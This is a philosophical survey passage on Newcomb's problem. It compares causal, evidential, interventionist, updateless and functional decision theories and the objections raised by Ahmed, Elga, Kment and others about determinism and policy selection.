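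In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) proposed a variant of Lewis's theory that avoids this problem. The agent calculates the value of intervening under each causal hypothesis, then averages the results, weighted by its unconditional confidence in each hypothesis. Schwarz at first thought that this made interventions redundant. If one hypothesis puts the million in the box and the other leaves it empty, two-boxing is better by $1,000 under both, with or without the arrow.

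After a conversation with Stern, Schwarz came to doubt, in *IDT again*, that even Stern's version recommends two-boxing. Each of these hypotheses makes the contents of the box certain, which conflicts with another standard axiom that rules out arrows the probabilities don't require. If there is only one hypothesis, and it includes the predictor's known success rate, the agent should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever the agent decides.

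*The Chances of Choices* takes a different approach, keeping EDT's norm and restricting what counts as a choice. Suppose every hypothesis the agent takes seriously gives its intervention X the same chance, c, and makes X independent of the forecast Y. If aᵢ is the agent's confidence in hypothesis i, then

P(X and Y) = Σᵢ aᵢ · c · Pᵢ(Y) = c · P(Y) = P(X) · P(Y)

X and Y are then also independent in the agent's beliefs. The intervention can't be evidence for one hypothesis over another if it was equally likely under all of them.

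Stern considers two conditions that would guarantee this. Under chance transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of its chance of choosing each option. Under chance indifference, a choice is genuine only if all the options have the same chance, so that nothing inclines the agent towards any of them before it decides. With two options, this means p = ½.

Chance indifference is hard to reconcile with a skilled predictor, since a predictor that can't foresee the choice is right only half the time when p = ½. A habitual one-boxer with p = 0.99 is easy to predict, but by this standard it doesn't make a genuine choice. Stern's defence of two-boxing therefore doesn't cover the agents whose policies make them most predictable. He acknowledges that the condition may be too strict, since upbringing and personality often dispose people to choose in particular ways. He doesn't object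 to people rejecting it for this reason, and thinks doing so could lead to a new argument against CDT's recommendations.

### Evidence about one's own choice

Stern prefers the stricter condition because of "exotic choices" (Stern, *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*), in which the agent already has evidence about the outcome of its choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. The cause could be smoking or a more dangerous genetic condition. Smoking can't change the baby's genes, and she would find it slightly unpleasant, so by causal reasoning she shouldn't smoke. But if she does smoke, this might explain the low weight, which makes the genetic condition less likely.

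For example, suppose that these are the only two causes, that either is sufficient, and that the genetic condition has a probability of 0.1. If she doesn't smoke, the baby must have the condition, but if she intervenes to smoke, the probability that it does is 0.1. An agent that maximises conditional expected utility will therefore smoke because doing so is good news about the baby's genes, even if it treats its options as interventions. The causal Markov condition allows the intervention and the genes to be correlated because they have a common effect, the baby's weight, which the oracle has revealed.

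Chance transparency doesn't help, because the woman may know all the chances. Chance indifference gives her a reason to handle the evidence differently. If the chance that she would smoke was ½ before the oracle spoke, it is now 0.91, so her choice is no longer genuine. Stern proposes that she update as though an outside intervention had made the baby underweight. Her options then keep their equal chances, and her smoking is not evidence about the baby's genes.

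*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) extends Glymour and Meek's approach to exotic situations, such as ones with crystal balls or time travellers. The standard Newcomb problem isn't exotic in this sense, because the agent has no evidence about anything its act causes.

### The tickle defence

EDT may also recommend two-boxing without appealing to interventions, as it does for the philosophy student in the game show. Suppose agents feel a tickle in the little finger exactly when they are inclined to one-box. In our example, an agent that checks for the tickle knows whether the box is full, so its act gives it no further evidence about the contents.

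| What the agent conditions on | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The act alone | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| An intervention | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| The act and a known inclination to one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The act and a known inclination to two-box | $0 | $1,000 |

Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that, from a causal decision theorist's point of view, this kind of EDT works by holding fixed the common cause of the act and the forecast.

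Real agents don't have such a tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out the reasoning. A common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through the agent's beliefs and desires. If the agent knows these, learning whether the common cause is present wouldn't change the probability of the act. Independence is symmetric, so the act can't change the probability of the common cause either, and can't be evidence about the box.

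The agent presumably gets this self-knowledge by deliberating. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation much as Joyce describes it, with the agent growing more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher value. He assumed that the gap between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes) closes as the agent becomes certain of what it will do, as it does in Jeffrey's urn example. The acts are again equally good when the gap is 0.001. Suppose the gap is 0.9 when p = ½, as in our example, and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p). An agent that starts out undecided then becomes steadily more confident that it will one-box, until p settles at 0.9997, where neither act is better. Only an agent that starts out almost certain that it will two-box ends up certain to do so.

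Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sees no reason for a rational agent to stop thinking at that point, since its act is still correlated with the contents of the box and further reflection might reveal why. In his model, the gap keeps closing as long as deliberation continues, whatever the agent expects to do. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but once the gap is below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value. The agent then starts to lean towards two-boxing and eventually becomes certain it will take both boxes.

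Khan confirms this result for Newcomb's problem but finds that it doesn't hold in Death in Damascus. Suppose survival adds 10 to your payoff and fleeing subtracts 1. Staying and fleeing are then equally good when two probabilities add up to 0.9: the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that you stay, and the probability that he is there given that you flee. If deliberation moves these probabilities towards each other at the same rate, their sum never changes. Your starting point alone then determines whether you end up certain to stay or certain to flee, whereas sophisticated versions of CDT recommend fleeing with probability 0.474.

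Huttegger accepts that his reconciliation fails if the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover by reflection. Such an agent thinks something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences what it does, and in Huttegger's terms it doesn't act with integrity. Lewis had similarly objected to Eells that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents who can't tell exactly how strong their beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, not asking whether every agent can use them.

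That is a fair answer to Lewis, but with the usual prizes even a very small gap in self-knowledge makes a difference. Suppose an agent knows that it is inclined to one-box, and the predictor can foresee a fraction r of its slips and leaves the box empty on those occasions. Then

V(one box) = 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r

The tickle defence fails if the predictor can foresee more than one slip in a thousand, because one-boxing is better when r is above 0.001. It also fails against an action predictor with 95% accuracy, because the gap stays at 0.9 however long the agent deliberates.

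An agent might be able to inspect all of its installed policy. If the predictor relied only on that policy, the agent's act gives the agent no further evidence about the box, and EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. But inspecting its own policy won't tell the agent what else the predictor examined.

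## Can causal decision theory advise an agent that believes its act is determined?

An agent may believe that the past and the laws of nature determine its act but not know which act. Even if this agent still has a decision to make, CDT requires a value for each option, including those the past and the laws rule out. Every proposal for supplying these values has a drawback, and some lead to one-boxing.

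### Acts that the past rules out

Solomon (2021), in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, argues that expected utilities are undefined whenever an agent's choice might be predetermined. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is certain that the past and the laws fix its act, and that the predictor foresaw the act without error. Only two states of the world are then possible:

| | Past and laws fix one-boxing; the box is full | Past and laws fix two-boxing; the box is empty |
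|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | No possible outcome |
| Agent takes both boxes | No possible outcome | $1,000 |

The agent can't influence the past or the laws, so CDT weights each state by its unconditional probability, just as it does with the contents of the box. If the agent thinks the states are equally likely, then

U(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × ?

The question mark stands for the value of one-boxing in a world whose past and laws rule out one-boxing. No world contains both, so the term and the sum are undefined. EDT avoids this problem because the second state has probability zero given one-boxing. It assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing.

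The problem arises even if the agent isn't certain of determinism. If it gives these two states a combined probability of one in a million, both sums still contain an undefined term. However, a fact that conflicts with an act causes trouble only if the agent can't influence it. "I will take both boxes" is incompatible with one-boxing, but the agent would make it false by one-boxing, so CDT needn't give it any weight when evaluating that act.

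Solomon describes three solutions. The agent can assume that its choice isn't predetermined, even if its evidence suggests otherwise. It can give the impossible combinations zero probability, which means abandoning the reasoning that supports two-boxing in every case. Or it can fill in the missing entries with what would have happened if it had acted differently. Those entries are the usual $0 and $1,001,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing as before. But this third solution gives the wrong results in cases devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

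### Ahmed's two bets

In one of these cases, from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, you must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world causes you to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't influence yesterday's state of the world, so CDT uses the same probability x for P whichever bet you take. Under CDT, Bet 1 is worth 11x − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11x − 10, so Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever x is. But if you are certain of determinism, you know that P is true exactly when you take Bet 2, which means that everyone who takes Bet 1 loses a dollar and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins one.

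In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment (2023) compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet. Not everyone thinks taking Bet 1 is a mistake, since the dominance argument for it also supports two-boxing. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz leans towards CDT's answer and thinks Ahmed's other case is the real challenge.

Suppose someone asks you whether a deterministic theory D is true, and you care only about answering correctly. If you are 90 per cent confident in D, you should obviously say yes. But many causal decision theorists rely on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. On this account, if you had acted differently, the past would have been the same until just before your act, when a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws.

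Suppose D is true and you say yes. If you had said no, something would have violated D, so "no" would also have been correct. Now suppose D is true and you say no. If you had said yes, something would again have violated D, so "yes" would also have been wrong. Let p be the probability that you say yes, and assume that it doesn't depend on whether D is true. If D is false, assume it would be false whatever you said. Then

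P("yes" would be correct) = 0.9p

P("no" would be correct) = 0.9p + 0.1

CDT therefore advises you to deny a theory you believe, whatever p is.

A causal decision theorist could respond by holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary. The philosopher Cian Dorr defends an account of counterfactuals on which the distant past would have been slightly different if you had acted differently. On this account, CDT advises you to say yes, but it gives bad advice about other bets. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow 2022) gives an example in which you are certain that the universe began in state c. The first bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and the second pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. If you take the first bet and win $10, Dorr's account implies that the second would have paid $11, because the universe would have begun differently if you had taken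 it. If you take the second and win $1, the account implies that the first would have paid nothing. CDT therefore recommends the second bet, although you are certain that it pays $9 less.

### Elga's dilemma

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) builds on Ahmed's cases to show that the difficulty isn't limited to particular accounts of counterfactuals. He describes two decisions about whether to raise your hand. In both, you think a deterministic theory D is more likely true than false.

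In the first decision, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. The second decision is a Newcomb problem. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You get a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if you keep your hand down. You can't influence the world of 1900, so keeping your hand down gets you an extra T whether or not H is true.

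Elga proves that three assumptions are inconsistent: that you should endorse D in the first decision, that you should keep your hand down in the second decision for any positive M and T, and that the correct decision theory is "suppositional". A suppositional theory values an act by supposing that you perform it, adjusting your probabilities accordingly and averaging the values of the outcomes. EDT adjusts the probabilities by conditioning on the act, and most versions of CDT do it by considering what would happen if you performed it. The proof also covers any other method that gives the act probability one and makes the same adjustment whatever the prizes are.

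The adjusted probabilities are as follows:

| | H and D | H and not D | Not H and D | Not H and not D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, H is true exactly when you raise your hand. Endorsing D is better in the first decision only if

a > d + f

Keeping your hand down is better in the second only if

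M(a + b) < Md + T

So a + b − d is less than T/M. Since T/M can be as small as we like, a + b can't be greater than d. But then a can't be greater than d either, which contradicts the first inequality.

If the second assumption applied only to payoffs of a million and a thousand dollars, a theory could give both answers as long as b + f was less than 0.001. But the argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on the amounts, so that restriction is little help to a causal decision theorist.

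A causal decision theorist wants to keep the probabilities of D and H fixed whichever act you suppose, since you can't influence either, but this is impossible if D is more likely true than false. Say D has a probability of 0.9 whichever act you suppose. Then H must have a probability of at least 0.9 if you suppose that you raise your hand and at most 0.1 if you suppose that you keep it down, so the probability of H has to change with the act.

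Elga is a causal decision theorist and doesn't say which assumption to give up. Joyce avoids the choice by denying that you face a real decision if D is true, and recommends evaluating your options assuming D is false. In Kment's counterexample, you choose between betting on determinism and betting on indeterminism. The first bet pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, you should take the second bet even if you are nearly certain of determinism. This seems a good reason to look for a theory that takes the deterministic possibilities into account.

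### Leaving out impossible outcomes

Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) proposes Selective Causal Decision Theory. Before calculating expected utilities, the agent discards every combination of act and state that it is certain would violate the laws. It then rescales the remaining probabilities for each act to add up to one. In Ahmed's bet on the past, the only remaining outcomes are a $1 loss from Bet 1 and a $1 win from Bet 2, so the agent takes Bet 2.

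They also use an example with three acts, in which each possible state rules out exactly one act. The first act pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. The second and third acts each pay $10 in both states that allow them. CDT recommends the first act if the state that rules it out is likely enough, though the agent is certain to get nothing from it. Selective CDT values the first act at zero and the others at $10 each. Joyce's reply doesn't apply here, because the agent can choose between two acts in every state.

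Selective CDT doesn't solve the problem of betting on the laws. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2023) suggests either of two additions to address it. One lets counterfactuals refer to impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are the same but the agent acts differently. The other describes the bets using rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible world.

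Kment objects that Selective CDT sometimes discards too little. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails, and you don't know the result. Raising your arm wins $1 if either the coin landed heads or the past and the laws determined that you would keep your arm down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and the past and the laws determined that you would keep it down. Given determinism, raising your arm wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.4, and keeping it down wins with probability 0.6. But each act could lawfully win or lose, so on Kment's reading Selective CDT discards nothing. It then recommends raising your arm, as ordinary CDT does.

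Kment's own theory evaluates each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect, including the laws. If you are certain that these facts leave every option open, the assumption adds nothing and the theory agrees with CDT. If you are certain that they determine your act, only the option you will take is compatible with them. Assuming that an option is compatible with them therefore amounts to assuming that you take it, so the theory agrees with EDT. If you are unsure, the value of an option is a weighted average of its causal and evidential values. The theory gives the right answer about the coin and recommends Bet 2 in Ahmed's bet on the past.

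Kment's theory usually recommends endorsing a deterministic theory you believe, but there are exceptions. Suppose there are three possibilities:

- D is true and determines that you will deny it (probability 0.6).
- D is true and determines that you will endorse it (probability 0.1).
- D is false and nothing determines your answer (probability 0.3).

Endorsing D is compatible with the second and third possibilities, and given that one of these holds, the probability that D is true is 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. Denying D is compatible with the first and third, and given that one of these holds, the probability that D is false is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Kment therefore recommends denying a theory you think is 70 per cent likely to be true. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it means giving up the principle that, if you can't influence either of two propositions, you should bet on the more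 probable one. Ahmed's case about the laws was troubling largely because CDT violates that principle.

### Holding the past and the laws fixed

Gallow changes the logic of counterfactuals so that the following can all be true in a deterministic world:

- If you had chosen differently, no law would have been violated.
- If you had chosen differently, the universe would have begun in the same state.
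- If you had chosen differently, some things that are actually true would have been false.

Standard accounts of counterfactuals don't allow the laws and the initial state to both stay the same when we suppose that you chose differently. These accounts accept the closure principle that if two claims would both have been true, anything that follows from them together would have been true as well. Under determinism, your actual choice follows from the laws and the initial state, so if both had stayed the same, you would have made the same choice. Gallow rejects the principle and evaluates counterfactuals by intervening on your choice in a causal model, which leaves the laws and the initial state unchanged.

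CDT can then recommend endorsing D in Elga's first decision and keeping your hand down in his second. However, the theory is no longer suppositional. Let D have probability 0.9 and H have probability 0.5. If you suppose that you raise your hand and hold both probabilities fixed, then D has probability 0.9 and not-H has probability 0.5. D and not-H can't both be true if you raise your hand, yet their probabilities add up to 1.4. This doesn't affect either of Elga's decisions, since the payoffs depend on D in one and on H in the other, but it would matter in a decision whose payoffs depended on both. Gallow's models require that the variables that jointly determine a payoff can take every combination of values, which your act, D and H can't.

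McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, keeps the standard logic but argues that what the agent holds fixed depends on the context. Each decision raises a question about the facts that will combine with the agent's act to produce an outcome, and the agent should hold the answer fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent should take both boxes. In a bet on D, the question is whether D is true, so the agent should bet on the theory it believes.

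The better choice in Ahmed's bet on the past depends on which question you ask. If you ask whether P is true, Bet 1 is better either way. But you can also ask first whether the deterministic laws you believe in are true, and ask about P only if they aren't. If the laws are true, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1, so someone nearly certain of them should take Bet 2. McNamara thinks Bet 2 is clearly right and develops a further method for decisions that raise competing questions.

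A one-boxer might argue the same way in Newcomb's problem by asking whether the forecast is correct, as in the second of Nozick's tables. McNamara's theory doesn't allow this, because the question must be about something the agent's act doesn't influence. You can't influence whether a law of nature is true, but your choice of boxes does influence whether the forecast is correct. The theory therefore gives a principled basis for treating the two cases differently, but it gives up the idea that one way of supposing an act is correct in every decision. Elga had mentioned this approach and warned that it is hard to say in general what an agent should hold fixed, especially in decisions that combine his two cases.

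### Letting beliefs change during deliberation

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) treats the laws of nature as a predictor that is always right. As you become more confident that you will raise your hand, you also become more confident that the laws predicted it. If the prizes influence which act you lean toward, they also influence your beliefs about the past. So you could start Elga's two decisions with the same probabilities and finish with different ones.

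Fusco illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken and thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that she will stay there tonight instead of taking a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken after predicting that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus after predicting that she would go. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so on Skyrms's model of deliberation she becomes increasingly confident that she will stay. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the prediction was that she would stay, and she gets $5 in Secaucus if she goes. Going is now better by $5 whatever she expects to do, so she becomes confident that she will go.

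Fusco requires only that an act be ratifiable, meaning that no alternative looks better as the agent becomes certain of performing it. Unlike Skyrms, Fusco therefore also allows the agent to go to Secaucus in the first problem, since going would look better once she was confident that she would go.

In Elga's first decision, you become confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that H is true. In his second, you become confident that you will keep it down, and therefore that H is false. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but you use a different set in each decision.

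This reply blocks the proof, but it doesn't explain how you can endorse D while holding the past fixed. If H has the same probability whichever act you suppose, then a + b = d, so a can't be greater than d + f, whatever probabilities you have at the end of deliberation. Endorsing D comes out better only if the past can vary with the act you suppose. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, on the grounds that what to do doesn't depend on it, but in Elga's first decision what to do does seem to depend on it.

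Fusco also considers a case where you face both decisions at once. Suppose you get $1,000 for keeping your hand down, and an eccentric offers you a further prize for answering correctly about D. If the prize is $100, keeping your hand down is better whatever the facts are. If it is $2,000 and you are nearly certain of D, you can expect to be $1,000 better off by raising your hand. This doesn't conflict with the argument for two-boxing, because neither act dominates the other when the prize is above $1,000.

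### Which replies still recommend two-boxing?

McNamara recommends two-boxing in the standard problem to an agent that is certain of determinism. Gallow's counterfactuals and Fusco's version of CDT also support two-boxing whether or not the agent thinks its act is determined.

Kment recommends one-boxing to an agent that is certain its act is determined, even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. With an accuracy of 0.99, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in EDT. If the agent is instead certain that the past gives one of the acts a chance of 0.9999 without determining it, and thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000. Critics find it implausible that such a small difference in belief should matter so much. Kment replies that in the second case the agent learns nothing new by assuming that an option is compatible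 with the unaffected facts, but in the first case this assumption implies that the agent will take that option.

On Kment's view, an agent that is unsure whether its act is determined will usually have to one-box. If it is undecided between the acts and its other beliefs are the same as in these examples, one-boxing is better when it thinks there is more than about a 0.2 per cent chance that its act is determined. Stern's averaging rule was similarly demanding about free will. Few people who have thought about determinism could be confident enough that it is false for Kment's view to advise them to take both boxes.

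Sandgren and Williamson say that Selective CDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. This is right if the agent thinks the laws allow a mistaken forecast. But if the agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct one, the rule seems to discard both outcomes in which the forecast is wrong, leaving $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon also doubts that their theory can recommend two-boxing in every version of the problem.

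They leave open whether the agent must be certain of a law violation or whether high confidence is enough. If certainty is required, an agent that is 99 per cent confident that the laws rule out winning Bet 1 should still take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a threshold, and a tiny change in confidence near that threshold can reverse its advice.

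## Should the agent evaluate whole policies rather than single acts?

CDT and EDT, as described so far, evaluate single acts. Policy selection evaluates whole policies, and the agent then does whatever the best policy prescribes for its situation. The difference is easiest to see when the agent can observe something before it acts.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money there. Otherwise it leaves the box empty. One time in a hundred it makes a mistake, and either fills a box it should have left empty or leaves empty a box it should have filled. The agent looks at both boxes and then chooses. Leaving randomisation aside, it has four possible policies:

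| Policy | Chance that the box is full | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One-box if full, two-box if empty | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| Always one-box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Two-box if full, one-box if empty | 0.01 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the million is there and take it when the predictor has wrongly left the box empty. Its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

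A varying policy therefore beats both constant ones, though it beats constant one-boxing by only $10. The agent benefits because the predictor foresees exactly how the agent's act will vary, and so knows that the agent will leave the $1,000 alone if the box is full. Tossing a coin in the standard problem, by contrast, can raise the agent's expected winnings because the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. The benefit of varying here depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor filled the box only for agents it expected to one-box whatever they saw, the conditional policy would be worth $10,990, while constant one-boxing would still be worth $990,000.

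An agent that looks first and then evaluates single acts always two-boxes. When the box is full, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000, and *Functional Decision Theory* shows that CDT and EDT each recommend taking both. EDT agrees with CDT here because the agent has already seen the contents, so its act gives no further evidence about them. When the box is empty, both theories recommend taking the $1,000. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the expected winnings of a CDT or EDT agent at $11,000.

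### Choosing a policy before looking

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, recommend that an agent first choose the best mapping from observations to acts, and then apply it to what it observes. Such an agent can still reason from its observations when that is the best policy, as it often is, but an agent that always reasons from its observations sometimes can't do what the best policy prescribes.

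The main example is blackmail. A researcher has an agent's source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million to stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, CDT recommends paying, since $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher predicts that a CDT agent will pay, and so releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never faces the demand. Refusing can be better even when the predictions are imperfect. If they are wrong with probability e, refusing costs 150e million dollars on average and paying costs 100(1 − e) million, so refusing is the better policy if e is below 0.4.

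Comparing whole policies isn't enough, however. The agent also has to use the probabilities it had before it looked. Suppose it instead sees that the box is full, becomes certain of this, and then compares the four policies in the table. The two that take both boxes when the million is there are now worth $1,001,000 and the other two are worth $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

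Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent also chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. This includes a predictor's simulation of the agent, which runs the same procedure and reaches the same result. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, relies on the same idea. They say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it, as a calculator and a person do when they each work out the same sum.

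An FDT agent that sees a full box reasons that the predictor examined the same procedure it is now using to respond to a full box. The box is full with probability 0.99 if that procedure one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes. The agent therefore takes one box, although it can see that taking both would pay $1,000 more.

### Policies as evidence

EDT can also take policies into account without being updateless. Everitt and colleagues study agents that act, observe the result and act again, and they define two versions of EDT for them. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from its history and its next act. A policy-evidential agent also uses what it would do in every later situation:

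P(next observation | history, next act)

P(next observation | history, next act, policy for later acts)

The policy-evidential and action-evidential agents can disagree. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent that may later meet a kitten can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet the kitten and takes this as evidence that it is healthy, so it doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent has no such evidence until a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor.

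Both agents would refuse an offer to look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing, because they know they would take both boxes after seeing inside. Suppose the box is initially equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Taking one box without looking is worth $990,000. Looking is worth $501,000 to the action-evidential agent, which doesn't yet treat its later two-boxing as evidence of what the box contains, and $11,000 to the policy-evidential agent, which does. Either agent would pay a large sum not to learn what is in the box. In the transparent problem they can't avoid seeing the contents, so both take two boxes.

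An agent could instead apply EDT to whole policies before looking and then stick to the result. It would choose the best policy in the table and also avoid a mistake that ordinary EDT makes in a case from Soares and Fallenstein. In their case, an agent thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. An EDT agent that receives the demand pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. CDT recommends refusing even when applied to single acts, since paying can't prevent the scandal.

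### Policies as causes

Whether evaluating policies changes CDT depends on what a policy is. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of an agent's future acts gives the same probabilities for its next observation as intervening only on its next act. This holds because interventions provide no evidence about the past, and later acts can't influence earlier observations. So if a policy is just a plan for future acts, policy-based CDT is the same as ordinary CDT.

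Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, arrives at a different theory by treating the policy as an earlier physical state of the agent, which causes both the forecast and the act. The agent evaluates an act A by intervening on that state:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ | do(policy is to do A in this problem)) · u(Oᵢ)

Each O is a possible outcome. In the standard problem, the theory gives one-boxing and two-boxing the same values as EDT does. Unlike EDT, it recommends smoking in Fisher's example, because the smoker's policy doesn't cause her gene. Barnett believes the theory is equivalent to Spohn's causal defence of one-boxing.

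A policy has causes of its own, so the theory needs a rule about where the policy begins. Otherwise, in a deterministic world, the agent could claim to be choosing the initial state of the universe. Barnett identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, such as a program's original source code. The initial state of the universe determines the code but doesn't implement it. Barnett admits it is harder to say in general why a gene that influences someone's choices isn't part of their policy.

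Under this rule, what an agent should do depends on where its code came from. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against another program running the same algorithm. If two students each copied the algorithm from a professor's whiteboard, the writing on the board is the policy of both programs, and the agent should cooperate. If the students wrote identical algorithms independently, each program has its own policy, and changing one wouldn't change the other, so the agent should defect. Under FDT, the agent should cooperate in both cases because the programs compute the same function. Barnett's version stays closer to CDT, but an agent that doesn't know where its code came from may not know what to do.

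### Imagining a policy the agent does not have

To compare policies, an agent has to work out what would happen under policies it doesn't have. This is difficult if the agent is a deterministic program. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* writes the agent's procedure as f and its situation as x. If f(x) = b, an agent considering c must ask what would happen if f(x) = c, even though f can't output c for x. EDT, CDT and FDT each construct a different hypothetical world in which the agent does c. EDT changes whatever is correlated with the act, CDT changes only the act and its effects, and FDT changes those and the outputs of other systems that run f.

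Barnett objects that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that supposes f(x) = c could prove that c has any value at all. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem, because people often reason well about logical claims they are unsure of. But in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein conceded that nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of such reasoning. Barnett avoids the contradiction by having the agent suppose that it runs a different procedure, which is false but not impossible, instead of supposing that the same procedure gives a different output.

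A proposal called policy-dependent source code applies a similar idea to agents that have read their own code. Suppose a robot reads that its code is A, sees a full box and takes only that box. Later it runs A and confirms that A always does this. If the robot had taken both boxes, its programmers would have written some other code, B, and the robot would have read B at the start. A predictor that examined B would probably have left the box empty. What the robot sees before it acts therefore depends on its whole policy, including acts it hasn't yet performed. This leads naturally to an updateless theory, and the robot never has to imagine A doing something that A doesn't do.

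But a world in which the programmers wrote different code may also differ from the real one in ways that mislead the robot. Suppose a robot has learned that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A robot that went right after the same experience might be most likely to exist in a world where going right pays $100. The real robot could then conclude that it should go right, merely because robots that do so tend to be in worlds where going right pays more. Defenders of the proposal reply that it is even stranger to imagine a payoff-maximising program choosing the lower payoff. That is a fair point against FDT, but their proposal still needs a rule for which differences between the two worlds the robot should ignore.

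### Do richer agents choose better?

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, replies that EDT agents get rich when the second box is opaque but end up as poor as CDT agents when both boxes are transparent. If wealth is a reason to prefer a theory, it favours one that recommends one-boxing in both problems, which neither EDT nor CDT does.

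Greene compares decision theory to experimental science and argues that the two sides disagree about what the experiment should vary. If we vary the act and keep the forecast fixed, two-boxing always adds $1,000. If we instead vary the agent's decision theory before the predictor examines the agent, those whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get $1 million. Greene prefers the second experiment because he thinks that when agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, any difference in their success should reflect how rational they are.

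Greene wouldn't treat every difference in success as evidence of how good a decision theory is. Newcomb's predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever theory leads the agent to it. A demon that killed everyone who accepted CDT would instead be punishing them for their theory, and their deaths would be no evidence of how good CDT is.

Joyce gives the two-boxers' usual reply that the agent can't change what is in the opaque box, so the wealth of agents that found more there is irrelevant to its choice. Barnett accepts this reply despite being a one-boxer.

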